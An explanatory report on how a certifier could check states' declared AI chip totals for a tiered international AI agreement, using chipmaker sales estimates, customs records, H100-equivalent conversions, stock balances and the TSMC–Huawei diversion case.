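# Checking States' Declared AI Compute Against Chipmaker, Customs and Cloud Records

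## What a state would declare, and who else holds matching records

Large AI models run on specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The computing capacity they provide is called "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that an international AI agreement be based on a count of chips. One possible version would sort states into tiers by how much AI computing hardware they hold, with heavier duties in the upper tiers, such as accepting inspections or giving advance notice of large training runs. Each state would report its own total, called its declared compute, and a certifier appointed by the parties would decide whether that total was sound enough to set the state's tier.

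A state just above a threshold has a reason to underreport. If the threshold is 250,000 chips, a government with 260,000 can avoid the upper tier's duties by leaving one or two data centres out of its declaration. If the upper tier also brings benefits, such as a seat on the governing council, a state with 240,000 chips has a reason to overreport by counting some that are broken or still on order. A state may also misreport by mistake, because its ministry has never surveyed the country's private data centres. In each case the certifier needs a figure that somebody else compiled, preferably for another purpose and before anyone knew it would affect a state's tier.

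As of late 2026, no such treaty exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, drafted a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), though they concede that the political will for it is missing. Their draft attaches duties to clusters of chips and to training runs, not to national totals, so a tier system would use their counting methods for a different purpose.

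A state's total AI compute is among the easier things to check from outside. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably learn what computations another performs, but that satellites and intelligence work can give a rough picture of its investment in chips and power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the number of AI chips in use among the quantities a verification system could track.

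Looking for the data centres themselves may be enough for big sites. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 top-end chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They call the prospects of finding a 1,000-chip site unclear and expect real difficulty below 100 chips. Fifty sites of 1,000 chips each could therefore escape satellite detection and still move a state from one tier to the next. However, the sellers of those chips would have records of them.

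### What the proposals would require

Most of the published designs start from a register of individual chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a system in which every cutting-edge AI chip carries a unique identifier. States would keep an international organisation informed of each chip's existence, location, technical specification and identifier, and of the machines that make such chips. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from a data centre's list and ask the operator to produce those chips. Baker offers the sketch to show that states could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, not as a policy recommendation.

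Random sampling catches a chip that is on the list but missing from the building. It can't catch chips that were never listed, so for those Baker turns to checks at the factory. Instruments on the chip-making machines could measure output. Monitors could compare the factory's purchases of materials with its reported production, and others could track what leaves the factory. A secret factory would still have to buy equipment, so equipment makers' sales offer a further check.

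Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also want a register, in which data-centre operators would list the chips they own and where they keep them. They rate its feasibility as high and its development time as under a year. They are more worried about existing chips, because there are already millions of relevant ones and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the cutting-edge ones.

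The MIRI draft treaty would require each party to submit a register of every chip cluster above a small size within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would list each cluster's location, chip type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Article VI would extend monitoring to production, from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation. A plant where this monitoring was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips.

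To account for existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose using sales records from the previous few years, supplied by chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and by server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors might see only samples of these records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This is persuasive for a state that imports its chips, but much less so for one with its own chip industry, because the seller answers to the same government that made the declaration.

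Two further papers propose a chain of custody for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a paper trail showing who is responsible for each advanced chip. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be liable, which would give every company a reason to vet its buyers. The paper argues that random audits would suffice, because a data centre capable of training a leading model needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal the diversion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would register chips at manufacture and have certified third parties audit large sites, with international funding for states that lack their own regulators. It warns that a custody system without routine checks risks becoming symbolic. Liability may also fail to deter diversion if the last recorded holder is a shell company with no assets.

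All of this depends on the state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need the suspected state's permission, such as inspections of chip factories, from those that do not, which include customs data and financial records. In the paper's example, customs data show a sudden surge in imports of high-performance chips to a region, far beyond what its declared facilities could need. The paper also notes that a state could evade the customs check by making chips at home or using older ones. A treaty could protect this kind of outside monitoring, but there is little precedent for that in agreements among many states. AMC Insights (2026) found ten clauses in past treaties that forbid interference with another party's national monitoring, all in bilateral agreements.

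A tier system would need more precision than these designs aim for. Baker's accounts need only be good enough to reveal very large numbers of hidden chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. An error of 3,000 chips may matter little in a search for a secret frontier project, but it is enough to put a state that is 2,000 chips below a threshold in the wrong tier.

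### One accelerator and its papers

The supply chain starts with a few companies and branches later. An accelerator's records typically begin at Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to the notes on the web version of the draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nvidia writes the specification, including the computing rate and memory needed for any later conversion, and sends a purchase order to a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Both companies keep a copy of the order.

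The foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC makes many processors at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and its production logs show how many wafers it ran for each customer. These logs are good evidence of how many processors TSMC made, but they don't show where the processors went. They also overstate the number of usable accelerators, because they include processors that will fail testing.

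Delivery records for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor, put an upper limit on how many AI accelerators could have been made. Two or three companies dominate the market for this memory. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that most proposals use as their yardstick, needs five working stacks, so half a million stacks can yield at most 100,000 H100s.

A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and the units that pass the tests receive serial numbers. This is the first stage at which a treaty has a finished object to count. The H100 also contains a private cryptographic key. Scher and Thiergart discuss using this key to prove a chip's identity and location electronically, but they suspect that a capable state could extract it from today's chips and make one chip pass for another.

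Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then mount the accelerators in machines, often eight to each, and their build records can link each accelerator's serial number to its server's. From this point, the commercial papers mostly describe servers. Some servers go straight to the company that will run them, and others pass through distributors and resellers. The buyer and seller in each sale both have a record of the invoice and delivery address, but a seller generally knows much more about its own buyer than about its buyer's buyer. Nvidia may know exactly how many accelerators it sold to a server maker but not which country they ended up in. This gap leaves room for diversion, the delivery of a chip to a user or country other than the one named in its papers.

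If the server crosses a border, the exporter and importer each file a declaration with their own country's customs office. Each declaration gives the value, the country at the other end and an HS code, the international number for that class of goods. Two governments therefore record the same shipment separately, and a certifier can compare their figures, which trade economists call mirror statistics. The code system's broad headings do not separate AI hardware from other goods. A bare processor falls under integrated circuits (heading 8542) and a finished server under computers (heading 8471), along with machines that contain no accelerator. If the exporting state restricts exports of the product, its licensing office also holds an export licence. The licence shows that the government allowed a shipment to a named buyer, but the shipment may never have taken place.

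The data-centre operator then enters the server in its asset register and, if it rents out capacity, opens a file for each customer. Years later it sells or scraps the server, and this step probably leaves the weakest records.

The declaring state has the least influence over the records of the foundry and the memory makers, but these also contain the least about where a chip is now. The asset register lists the chip's exact rack, but whoever keeps it is often subject to the declaring state's laws. A certifier would have to use invoices and customs entries to link the manufacturing records to the asset register, and would depend on a handful of producing states for the manufacturing records.

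### Adding unlike chips together

A count of chips means little if one chip does seven times the work of another. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Scher and colleagues set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, the rate of one H100. For any other accelerator:

H100e = peak rate of the chip in TFLOP/s ÷ 989

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit within US export limits, and rates it at 148 TFLOP/s. One H20 is therefore about 0.15 H100e (148 ÷ 989), and 100,000 of them are roughly 15,000 H100e.

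The parties would have to agree on which peak rate to use. Manufacturers also advertise a higher rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. For the H100, the sparse rate is twice the ordinary one. A state that divided sparse rates by 989 would double its total without adding any chips. Scher and colleagues avoid this by specifying non-sparse rates.

Memory is a harder problem, because the H100e doesn't measure it. An H20 has 96 gigabytes against the H100's 80, which makes it far more useful for running finished models than its rating of 0.15 H100e suggests. Scher and colleagues regard speed as the more important measure overall, but they define a cluster as needing monitoring if it exceeds either 16 H100e of computing rate or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of H20s would pass the memory limit with 14 chips but would need 107 to pass the computing limit.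 A tier threshold in H100e alone would therefore favour a state that had stocked up on such chips.

### The stock balance

With a common unit, a certifier can estimate what a state ought to hold from records of what went in and what came out:

expected stock = imports + domestic production − re-exports − retired chips

The sum runs from the first chips that still matter, or else from an agreed opening stock. For an imaginary state, in H100e:

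- Into the stock: 300,000 imported + 40,000 made at home = 340,000
- Out of the stock: 50,000 re-exported + 20,000 retired = 70,000
- Expected stock: 340,000 − 70,000 = 270,000

If this state declares 240,000 chips and the threshold is 250,000, the missing 30,000 determine its tier. They might be in a hidden data centre, but they might equally be in uninstalled servers in a warehouse or result from a wrong conversion from servers to chips. The same gap would appear without any concealment if the state had imported 270,000 chips and the records overstated the figure by one ninth, at 300,000. Deciding how large a discrepancy must be to count as evidence is a statistical problem, and nuclear inspectors have long experience of it.

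Retirement is the term a state can most easily inflate, since it need only claim that old chips are gone. Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. If the imaginary state held certificates for only 5,000 of its 20,000 retired chips, its expected stock would rise to 285,000. The rule is harsh on honest operators who threw chips away before anyone asked for certificates, but without it a state could hide as many chips as it liked by claiming to have retired them.

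Smuggled chips are missing from the recorded imports of the state that receives them, so that state's expected stock comes out too low. They are also missing from the recorded re-exports of the state they left, so its expected stock comes out too high, and a country the chips only passed through can appear to be hiding them. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At the top of that range, smuggled chips alone would put a state over a threshold of 250,000.

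### On its territory, in its ownership, or at its service

So far "a state's compute" has meant the chips inside its borders. It could also reasonably mean the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, or the chips its companies use. With cloud computing, these three definitions can give different totals. Suppose a company from state A owns a data centre in state B with 20,000 H100e and rents all of it to a developer from state C. The chips count towards B's total by territory, A's by ownership and C's by use. If A declares what its companies own and B declares what is on its territory, both states count the same hardware. If A instead declares by territory and B by ownership, neither state counts it.

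Each count also calls for different records.

| What the state counts | Records that could confirm it | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | Customs entries, delivery addresses, inspections | Capacity its companies rent or own abroad |
| Chips its companies own | Sales invoices, company accounts | Foreign-owned chips at home, rented capacity |
| Chips its companies use | Cloud providers' customer and billing files | Idle chips, chips its companies rent to foreigners |

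The proposals tend to assign chips to the state where they are located. The register in the MIRI draft must give a cluster's location, but the required entries do not include its owner or user. Scher and Thiergart would record owners too, but they argue that concentrating chips in a few places helps verification mainly because of where the chips are, whoever owns or uses them. Location is surely what matters for inspections, since an inspector has to enter a building, but it is a weaker measure of how much AI a country can develop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can get around checks based on tracing shipments by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. State C in the example could be in the lowest tier, with no chips at all, and still train a large model on rented ones.

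The notes to the web version of the draft treaty discuss a similar case, a country outside the treaty. The ban on selling it chips would not stop it from renting them in a member state. Monitors would still watch those chips for forbidden training, and the notes suggest that members could also ban outsiders from renting altogether. To enforce a rental ban, members would need to know who the cloud providers' customers are.

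## Nvidia's sales: how many chips, and to whom

Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI chip production* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A certifier would therefore want to start with Nvidia's order books, but these are private, so outsiders have to work from its published accounts. The most thorough public attempt to do this is Epoch AI's open database *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates how many AI chips Nvidia and the other large designers have sold. It uses company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage that a certifier could also obtain.

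### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which the company splits into networking and "compute". In the fiscal year to January 2025, the division earned $115.3 billion, including $102.3 billion from compute. Epoch AI excludes revenue from software and cloud services, which is probably between 1% and 5% of the compute revenue.

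The next step is to divide the remainder among chip models, since some cost three times as much as others. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives often tell investors roughly how each product is selling. They said Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter.

Prices are harder to determine, because Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020. Reports from 2024 put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000. Some of these prices may include a share of the server around the chip, which adds 38% in one cost estimate. Epoch AI settled on a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year.

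Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips. For the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, at about $37,000 a chip:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

The main Blackwell chip, the B200, is rated at about 2.5 H100e, so these chips total roughly 750,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates their price at $33,000 to $42,000, which gives a range of 660,000 to 840,000 H100e. That 180,000 H100e gap comes from uncertainty about one price in one quarter, and it is almost three quarters of the 250,000 H100e threshold in the earlier example.

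For the last conversion, Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit. The choice rarely matters, because a chip's 8-bit rate is usually twice its 16-bit rate. The mix of chip models matters much more, as the estimates for October to December 2024 show. They come from the January 2026 edition of the data, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Nvidia chip | Units sold | H100e |
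|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 681,000 (580,000–797,000) | 681,000 (580,000–797,000) |
| B200 | 201,000 (172,000–235,000) | 508,000 (434,000–593,000) |
| H20 | 325,000 (251,000–424,000) | 49,000 (38,000–63,000) |

The H20 made up 27% of the units but only 4% of the computing power. If a supplier reported only "100,000 units" to a certifier, the total could be 15,000 H100e if the chips were H20s or about 253,000 H100e if they were B200s. The B200s would put the state over the threshold.

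### How good the totals are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales by all chip designers at more than 15 million H100e. A correction three months later implies about 20 million. The total must now be well above that, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

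Most of the 90% ranges in the database run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If an estimate for a single state were equally uncertain, a central figure of 250,000 would have a range of about 170,000 to 375,000. The Nvidia ranges are narrower. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips, and it has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines other organizations' estimates. For Huawei's 2025 output, these range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips, which may include only chips made entirely in China, to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

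Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 6 million Blackwells, not counting China. For Blackwell he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each chip package contains two, so the comparable number is 3 million. A treaty would have to define "chip", because the same confusion could double or halve a declared total.

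Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper estimate is close to the number Huang disclosed, but it isn't independent of it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales database describes a programming error that had set the prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. With the error fixed, the model produced more Hoppers than Huang had disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. The Blackwell estimate is a better test, and it is 15% too low. The missing 460,000 chips would amount to over 1.1 million H100e.

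The database also counts delivered chips, whether or not they are working. It does not subtract retired chips, and it leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. The delay between delivery and installation matters more because sales are growing quickly. If quarterly sales grow steadily by 2.5 times a year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all chips ever sold. A certifier who treated all of those chips as installed could overstate the working stock by a quarter.

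### Who owns them

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* announced a second dataset, which breaks down the same chips by the company that owns them. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its customers' purchases, so the dataset's *Methodology* uses different evidence for each kind of buyer.

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each company's share, and they put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or about 21% of data-centre revenue. The researchers compared these shares with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. Meta's spending had grown so fast in 2025 that a constant 11% share looked too low, so the researchers raised it to about 13%.

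A share of revenue still isn't a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less for each one. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then compared with the market average they receive

chips per dollar = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 6% more chips than their revenue share suggests.

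CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is much better documented because it had to file detailed accounts before its stock-market listing. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. That is 1,472 watts of added capacity for each added chip. In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using power figures for each model. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of the year, including chips awaiting installation. The installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent during 2025, and CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion. A certifier could use power, chip and rental income figures in the same way to check an operator's declaration without asking Nvidia for information.

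The dataset assumes that Chinese customers bought the models Nvidia designed for China. Its central estimate is 400,000 H100e of official purchases since 2022. It lists smuggled chips separately, with a range of 300,000 to 1.6 million for 2024 and 2025.

The dataset groups the remaining buyers in a category called "Other", which accounts for roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, along with government-backed projects in countries such as Canada, France and the Netherlands. This is a problem for a tier system because the states whose tier is in doubt are likely to be middle-sized buyers, which the dataset doesn't list separately.

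Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't provide national totals for the hyperscalers because it assigns each chip to the company that owns it, wherever the data centre is. For example, it counts chips at Microsoft sites in Sweden and Texas together.

### One million chips counted twice

"Other" is total sales minus the chips of every named owner. If the subtraction misses an owner, that owner's chips are counted twice, once under its own name and once under "Other". This happened with Oracle. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owners dataset reports a correction on 15 April 2026, nine days after the launch. Outdated and inconsistent figures had inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%.

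The mistake was in how the estimates were combined. Nobody had hidden any chips, and the purchase estimates could all have been right. The published error ranges would not have revealed the mistake, because they describe uncertainty about prices, shares and quantities. The sales database did not contain the error, so anyone who added up the owners' chips and compared the sum with total sales would have found a million H100e too many.

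A treaty ledger could have the same safeguard if one team compiled what the makers sold and another compiled what the states declared. Comparing the worldwide totals can show that declarations exceed sales by a million H100e, four times the example threshold, but not which state's figure is wrong. It would also miss a double count in one state that cancelled an omission in another.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

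The revenue-by-country figures in Nvidia's annual reports don't reliably show a certifier where the chips went. In the report for the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the place where it billed the customer, and many customers run their invoicing through Singapore while the goods go somewhere else. The report therefore attributes 18% of revenue to Singapore, or about $23.7 billion out of $130.5 billion, but puts shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue.

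The difference between the billing and shipping figures would be enough to put Singapore in the wrong tier. If Singapore's purchases had the same mix of products as the rest of Nvidia's sales and cost the average H100 price for 2024, the billing figure would correspond to about 660,000 H100s and the shipping figure to fewer than 75,000.

A breakdown by customers' headquarters would measure ownership, so it would credit the United States with every chip that an American company installed in Malaysia or Ireland. A breakdown by delivery address comes closest to a territorial count, but the address may belong to a factory that builds the chips into servers and exports them. Before using any supplier's country figures, a certifier would need to know which definition the supplier used and whether it had changed since the previous year, because a change in definition could look like a movement of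 chips.

### What Nvidia's own files would add

With access to Nvidia's internal records, a certifier could skip most of the estimation. The company knows how many units of each model it shipped, so the certifier would not need to guess prices. Nvidia can also connect serial numbers to orders. If the state's declaration listed serial numbers too, the certifier could match the two lists chip by chip. If 30,000 chips were missing from the declaration, an inspector could start with the order and delivery address for each one, which a gap in a stock balance would not provide.

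Support files could add evidence from years after the sale, including from companies that never dealt with Nvidia's sales staff. An operator that asks for a replacement for a failed chip or for help with a faulty server will normally have to identify the unit and say where it is. However, an operator with smuggled chips has strong reason not to ask, and large operators may do their own repairs, so these files are more useful for confirming declared chips than for finding hidden ones.

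Resale is a greater weakness, and it affects most of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from H100 servers that Nvidia packaged itself. Other server makers assemble or sell most of the rest.

Nvidia's statements about how much the hyperscalers buy must therefore depend partly on its knowledge of what the server makers will do with the chips. It probably has a good idea for Microsoft, which orders on a huge scale and plans with Nvidia directly. It probably knows much less about a distributor that sells 200 servers to a small cloud company, which then resells half of them. Anyone tracing those chips would get no further than the first company that kept poor records or lied.

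### Chips that a company makes for itself

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres. They rent the computing power to customers but have generally kept the chips, so there may be no sale to an outside buyer to record.

Broadcom's accounts give some indication of how much Google spends on its own chips, called TPUs. Google buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design and orders production from TSMC. In its 2024 fiscal year, Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors. Its executives said that custom processors made up roughly 65% to 70% of that, which comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The other main customer, Meta, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

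No published price exists to divide this by, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, plus Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells to Google for $2,500. At a 50% margin, the price would be $2,000, and the same revenue would mean 25% more chips. The mix of TPU generations also adds uncertainty. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%. Broadcom now ships TPUs in large quantities, with about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e.

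Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to count from outside, because Amazon owns the company that designs them and its outside design partners earn comparatively little from the work. Epoch AI first estimated the total from two large data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, which it had studied using satellite data and Amazon's statements. The two sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch then made assumptions about their share of Amazon's total and arrived at 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its estimate to match.

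That change, based on one sentence in an earnings release, cut the world total by more than 700,000 H100e. Amazon had little reason to understate the number to investors, but it might have a reason to do so under a treaty if a lower count kept its home government out of a tier with heavier duties. In that case, the best check would come from Amazon's suppliers, above all TSMC.

Companies may also start selling in-house chips to outside buyers. Broadcom has planned to sell TPUs directly to the AI developer Anthropic from 2026. A ledger that still assigned every TPU to Google would list those chips under the wrong owner, and would count them twice if Anthropic also declared them.

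### The case for secrecy

Chip companies would object strongly to opening these files. An AI developer's orders show how much capacity it will have months later, which its competitors would want to know. Anyone with both the revenue and the quantity for a customer can calculate the price, and other buyers would then demand the same discount. Unpublished shipment figures could move share prices. Delivery addresses would help thieves or saboteurs, and some may belong to military or intelligence agencies.

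These arguments are much stronger for some data than for others. Prices are the most sensitive, and a certifier doesn't need them. Epoch AI's researchers need them only because they lack quantities. Total quantities seem much less sensitive, since Huang and Amazon both volunteered them when it suited them, and CoreWeave published its chip count to sell shares. Analysts also sell detailed estimates of who buys what, so a competitor who buys these is already fairly well informed.

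Suppliers could report totals by country, model and half-year, leaving out customers and prices. This works well for a large market. In a small one, a single company may have bought nearly every B200 in the country, and the national total would then reveal its order. Statistical offices often withhold such figures, but here a state's tier could depend on them. The certifier would have to receive them in confidence and publish only the tier. Delaying publication would also protect business plans, but the figures would be out of date. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month-old figure is more than a third too low.

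An independent auditor could read Nvidia's orders under a duty of confidentiality, compare them with the state's declaration, and tell the certifier only whether the two agreed within a set margin. To compare serial numbers, the supplier and the state could each scramble their lists with the same secret key before handing them over. The auditor would see which entries matched but could not read the numbers, and the supplier would identify only the chips that the state had failed to declare. This check would fail if the supplier and the state agreed on a false list beforehand, which is a real danger where the state controls the supplier.

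Ordinary financial audits would not show where Nvidia's chips went. They test whether Nvidia earned the revenue it reports, so a genuine invoice to a customer in Singapore is good evidence even if the chips went to Texas. A treaty audit would have to trace the chips as well as the payments, which would require another company's cooperation at every resale.

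## TSMC's production records and the chips that reached Huawei

TSMC's production logs cover chips from many designers, so they could fill many of the gaps in Nvidia's accounts. A case revealed in October 2024 suggests how far a certifier could rely on the logs.

TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in September 2020, after the US imposed sanctions on it. Huawei designs its own AI accelerators, the Ascend series, but still needed a foundry to make them. According to a letter from the US House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC produced about $500 million worth of wafers in 2023 and 2024 for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own products. The committee says Sophgo was a front and the dies went to Huawei.

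TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study the components, opened an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. It told TSMC before publishing, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Stops Supplying Customer, After Discovery Of Restricted Chip*, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, adds that TSMC had received a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Ascend. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo around the same time. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei and sent TSMC an investigation report to prove it, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The US later put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers.

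The usual estimate of how many dies reached Huawei comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them, but CSIS could not confirm this. Another think tank, IFP, also puts Huawei's purchases at over 2 million. It says TSMC made more than 3 million dies in total for Chinese companies' AI work, only some of them in breach of US rules.

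TSMC may have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, which describes a different export case, gives the legal maximum as twice the value of the transaction, which is $1 billion for a transaction of $500 million. In August 2026, 22 months after the discovery, the House committee still called the penalty "potential". A certifier who must set tiers every year could not wait for a case like this to finish.

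TSMC knew from its production and billing how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, but it was wrong about who would end up with the dies. This error would not affect a world total, which counts each die once regardless of who owns it. It might not have affected China's total either, because Sophgo, like Huawei, was Chinese. But if the front company had been in Singapore, a certifier who assigned TSMC's output by customer would have credited Singapore with 2 million dies that were in China.

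### From wafers to accelerators

A certifier with TSMC's logs would have to convert wafers into accelerators:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield

CSIS gives the area of an Ascend 910B die as 665.61 mm² and estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer 300 mm across. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 106, but rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S* allows for this:

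dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

Some of these dies will have defects, and the share that work is the yield. CSIS gives no TSMC yield for the Ascend, but it reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to the same generation of TSMC's process in 2020. Huawei's newer accelerator, the Ascend 910C, combines two 910B dies, and about 75% of them survive packaging. For an order of 60,000 wafers, a number chosen here to match the reported 2 million dies:

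- Dies on the wafers: 60,000 × 80 = 4.8 million
- Working dies: 4.8 million × 41.5% ≈ 2 million
- Pairs of working dies: 2 million ÷ 2 = 1 million
- Finished 910Cs: 1 million × 75% = 750,000

At $500 million, the order would have cost about $8,300 a wafer. A certifier could compare that figure with TSMC's real prices to see whether the invoices matched the production log.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance when running trained models. By that measure, 750,000 of them would perform like about 450,000 H100s, though their total in H100e would be somewhat different. Sophgo's order alone could therefore have put a state well over the 250,000 threshold in the earlier example.

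The result depends heavily on the yield. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, also makes Ascend dies, and CSIS's sources say only about 20% of them fully work. With that yield, 60,000 wafers would produce 360,000 910Cs, equivalent to 216,000 H100s, and the state would be under the threshold. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40% for SMIC. CSIS's sources dispute this, and CSIS suggests the higher figure may include dies that work at reduced performance. A treaty would have to specify whether those dies count. A certifier would also need the test results for each batch, which TSMC may not have if another company tests the dies.

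### Checking the wafers against packaging and memory

Packaging capacity and the supply of high-bandwidth memory both limit how many accelerators the world can make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) announced a dataset that estimates how much packaging, memory and advanced wafer output was used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025 by the largest American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

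The four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers, because phones and PCs need them too. But the companies used 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, known as CoWoS, and nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. Hidden AI production would therefore be much easier to detect in packaging and memory records than in wafer logs. If a company used 1% of the advanced wafers for AI dies disguised as phone processors, it would add about 9% to the four companies' output, but this would be easy to miss in the wafer logs. If TSMC also packaged the dies, they would take up more than 7% of its CoWoS capacity, which would be much harder to explain.

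Packaging records also put an upper limit on total accelerator production. If the four companies use at least 80% of CoWoS capacity, everyone else has at most 20%. Even if all of that went into similar accelerators, total production would be at most 25% higher than the four companies' own.

However, this ceiling covers only chips that TSMC packages. The dies that went to Huawei left TSMC unpackaged, so they would not have appeared in its packaging records. They would also have been absent from Epoch AI's wafer estimates, which cover only TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, because the Ascend die was made on the older 7-nanometre process.

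Memory is a better check on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, as new US restrictions were being introduced. If Huawei had received all of them, it would have had seven stacks for each of its million pairs of dies, compared with the five an H100 needs. Other Chinese companies were also buying, but news of the planned restrictions had leaked in August, so Huawei had probably been stockpiling for months. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough memory for at least a year's production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies. A lack of memory therefore probably didn't prevent Huawei from using most of the dies.

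The stockpiling also appears in the dataset, where the share of high-bandwidth memory that the four American companies did not use rose to about 38% in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI warns that such remainders can also include unused capacity, suppliers' stock and errors in its own model. The memory makers' delivery records could help distinguish between these explanations because they would list the buyers.

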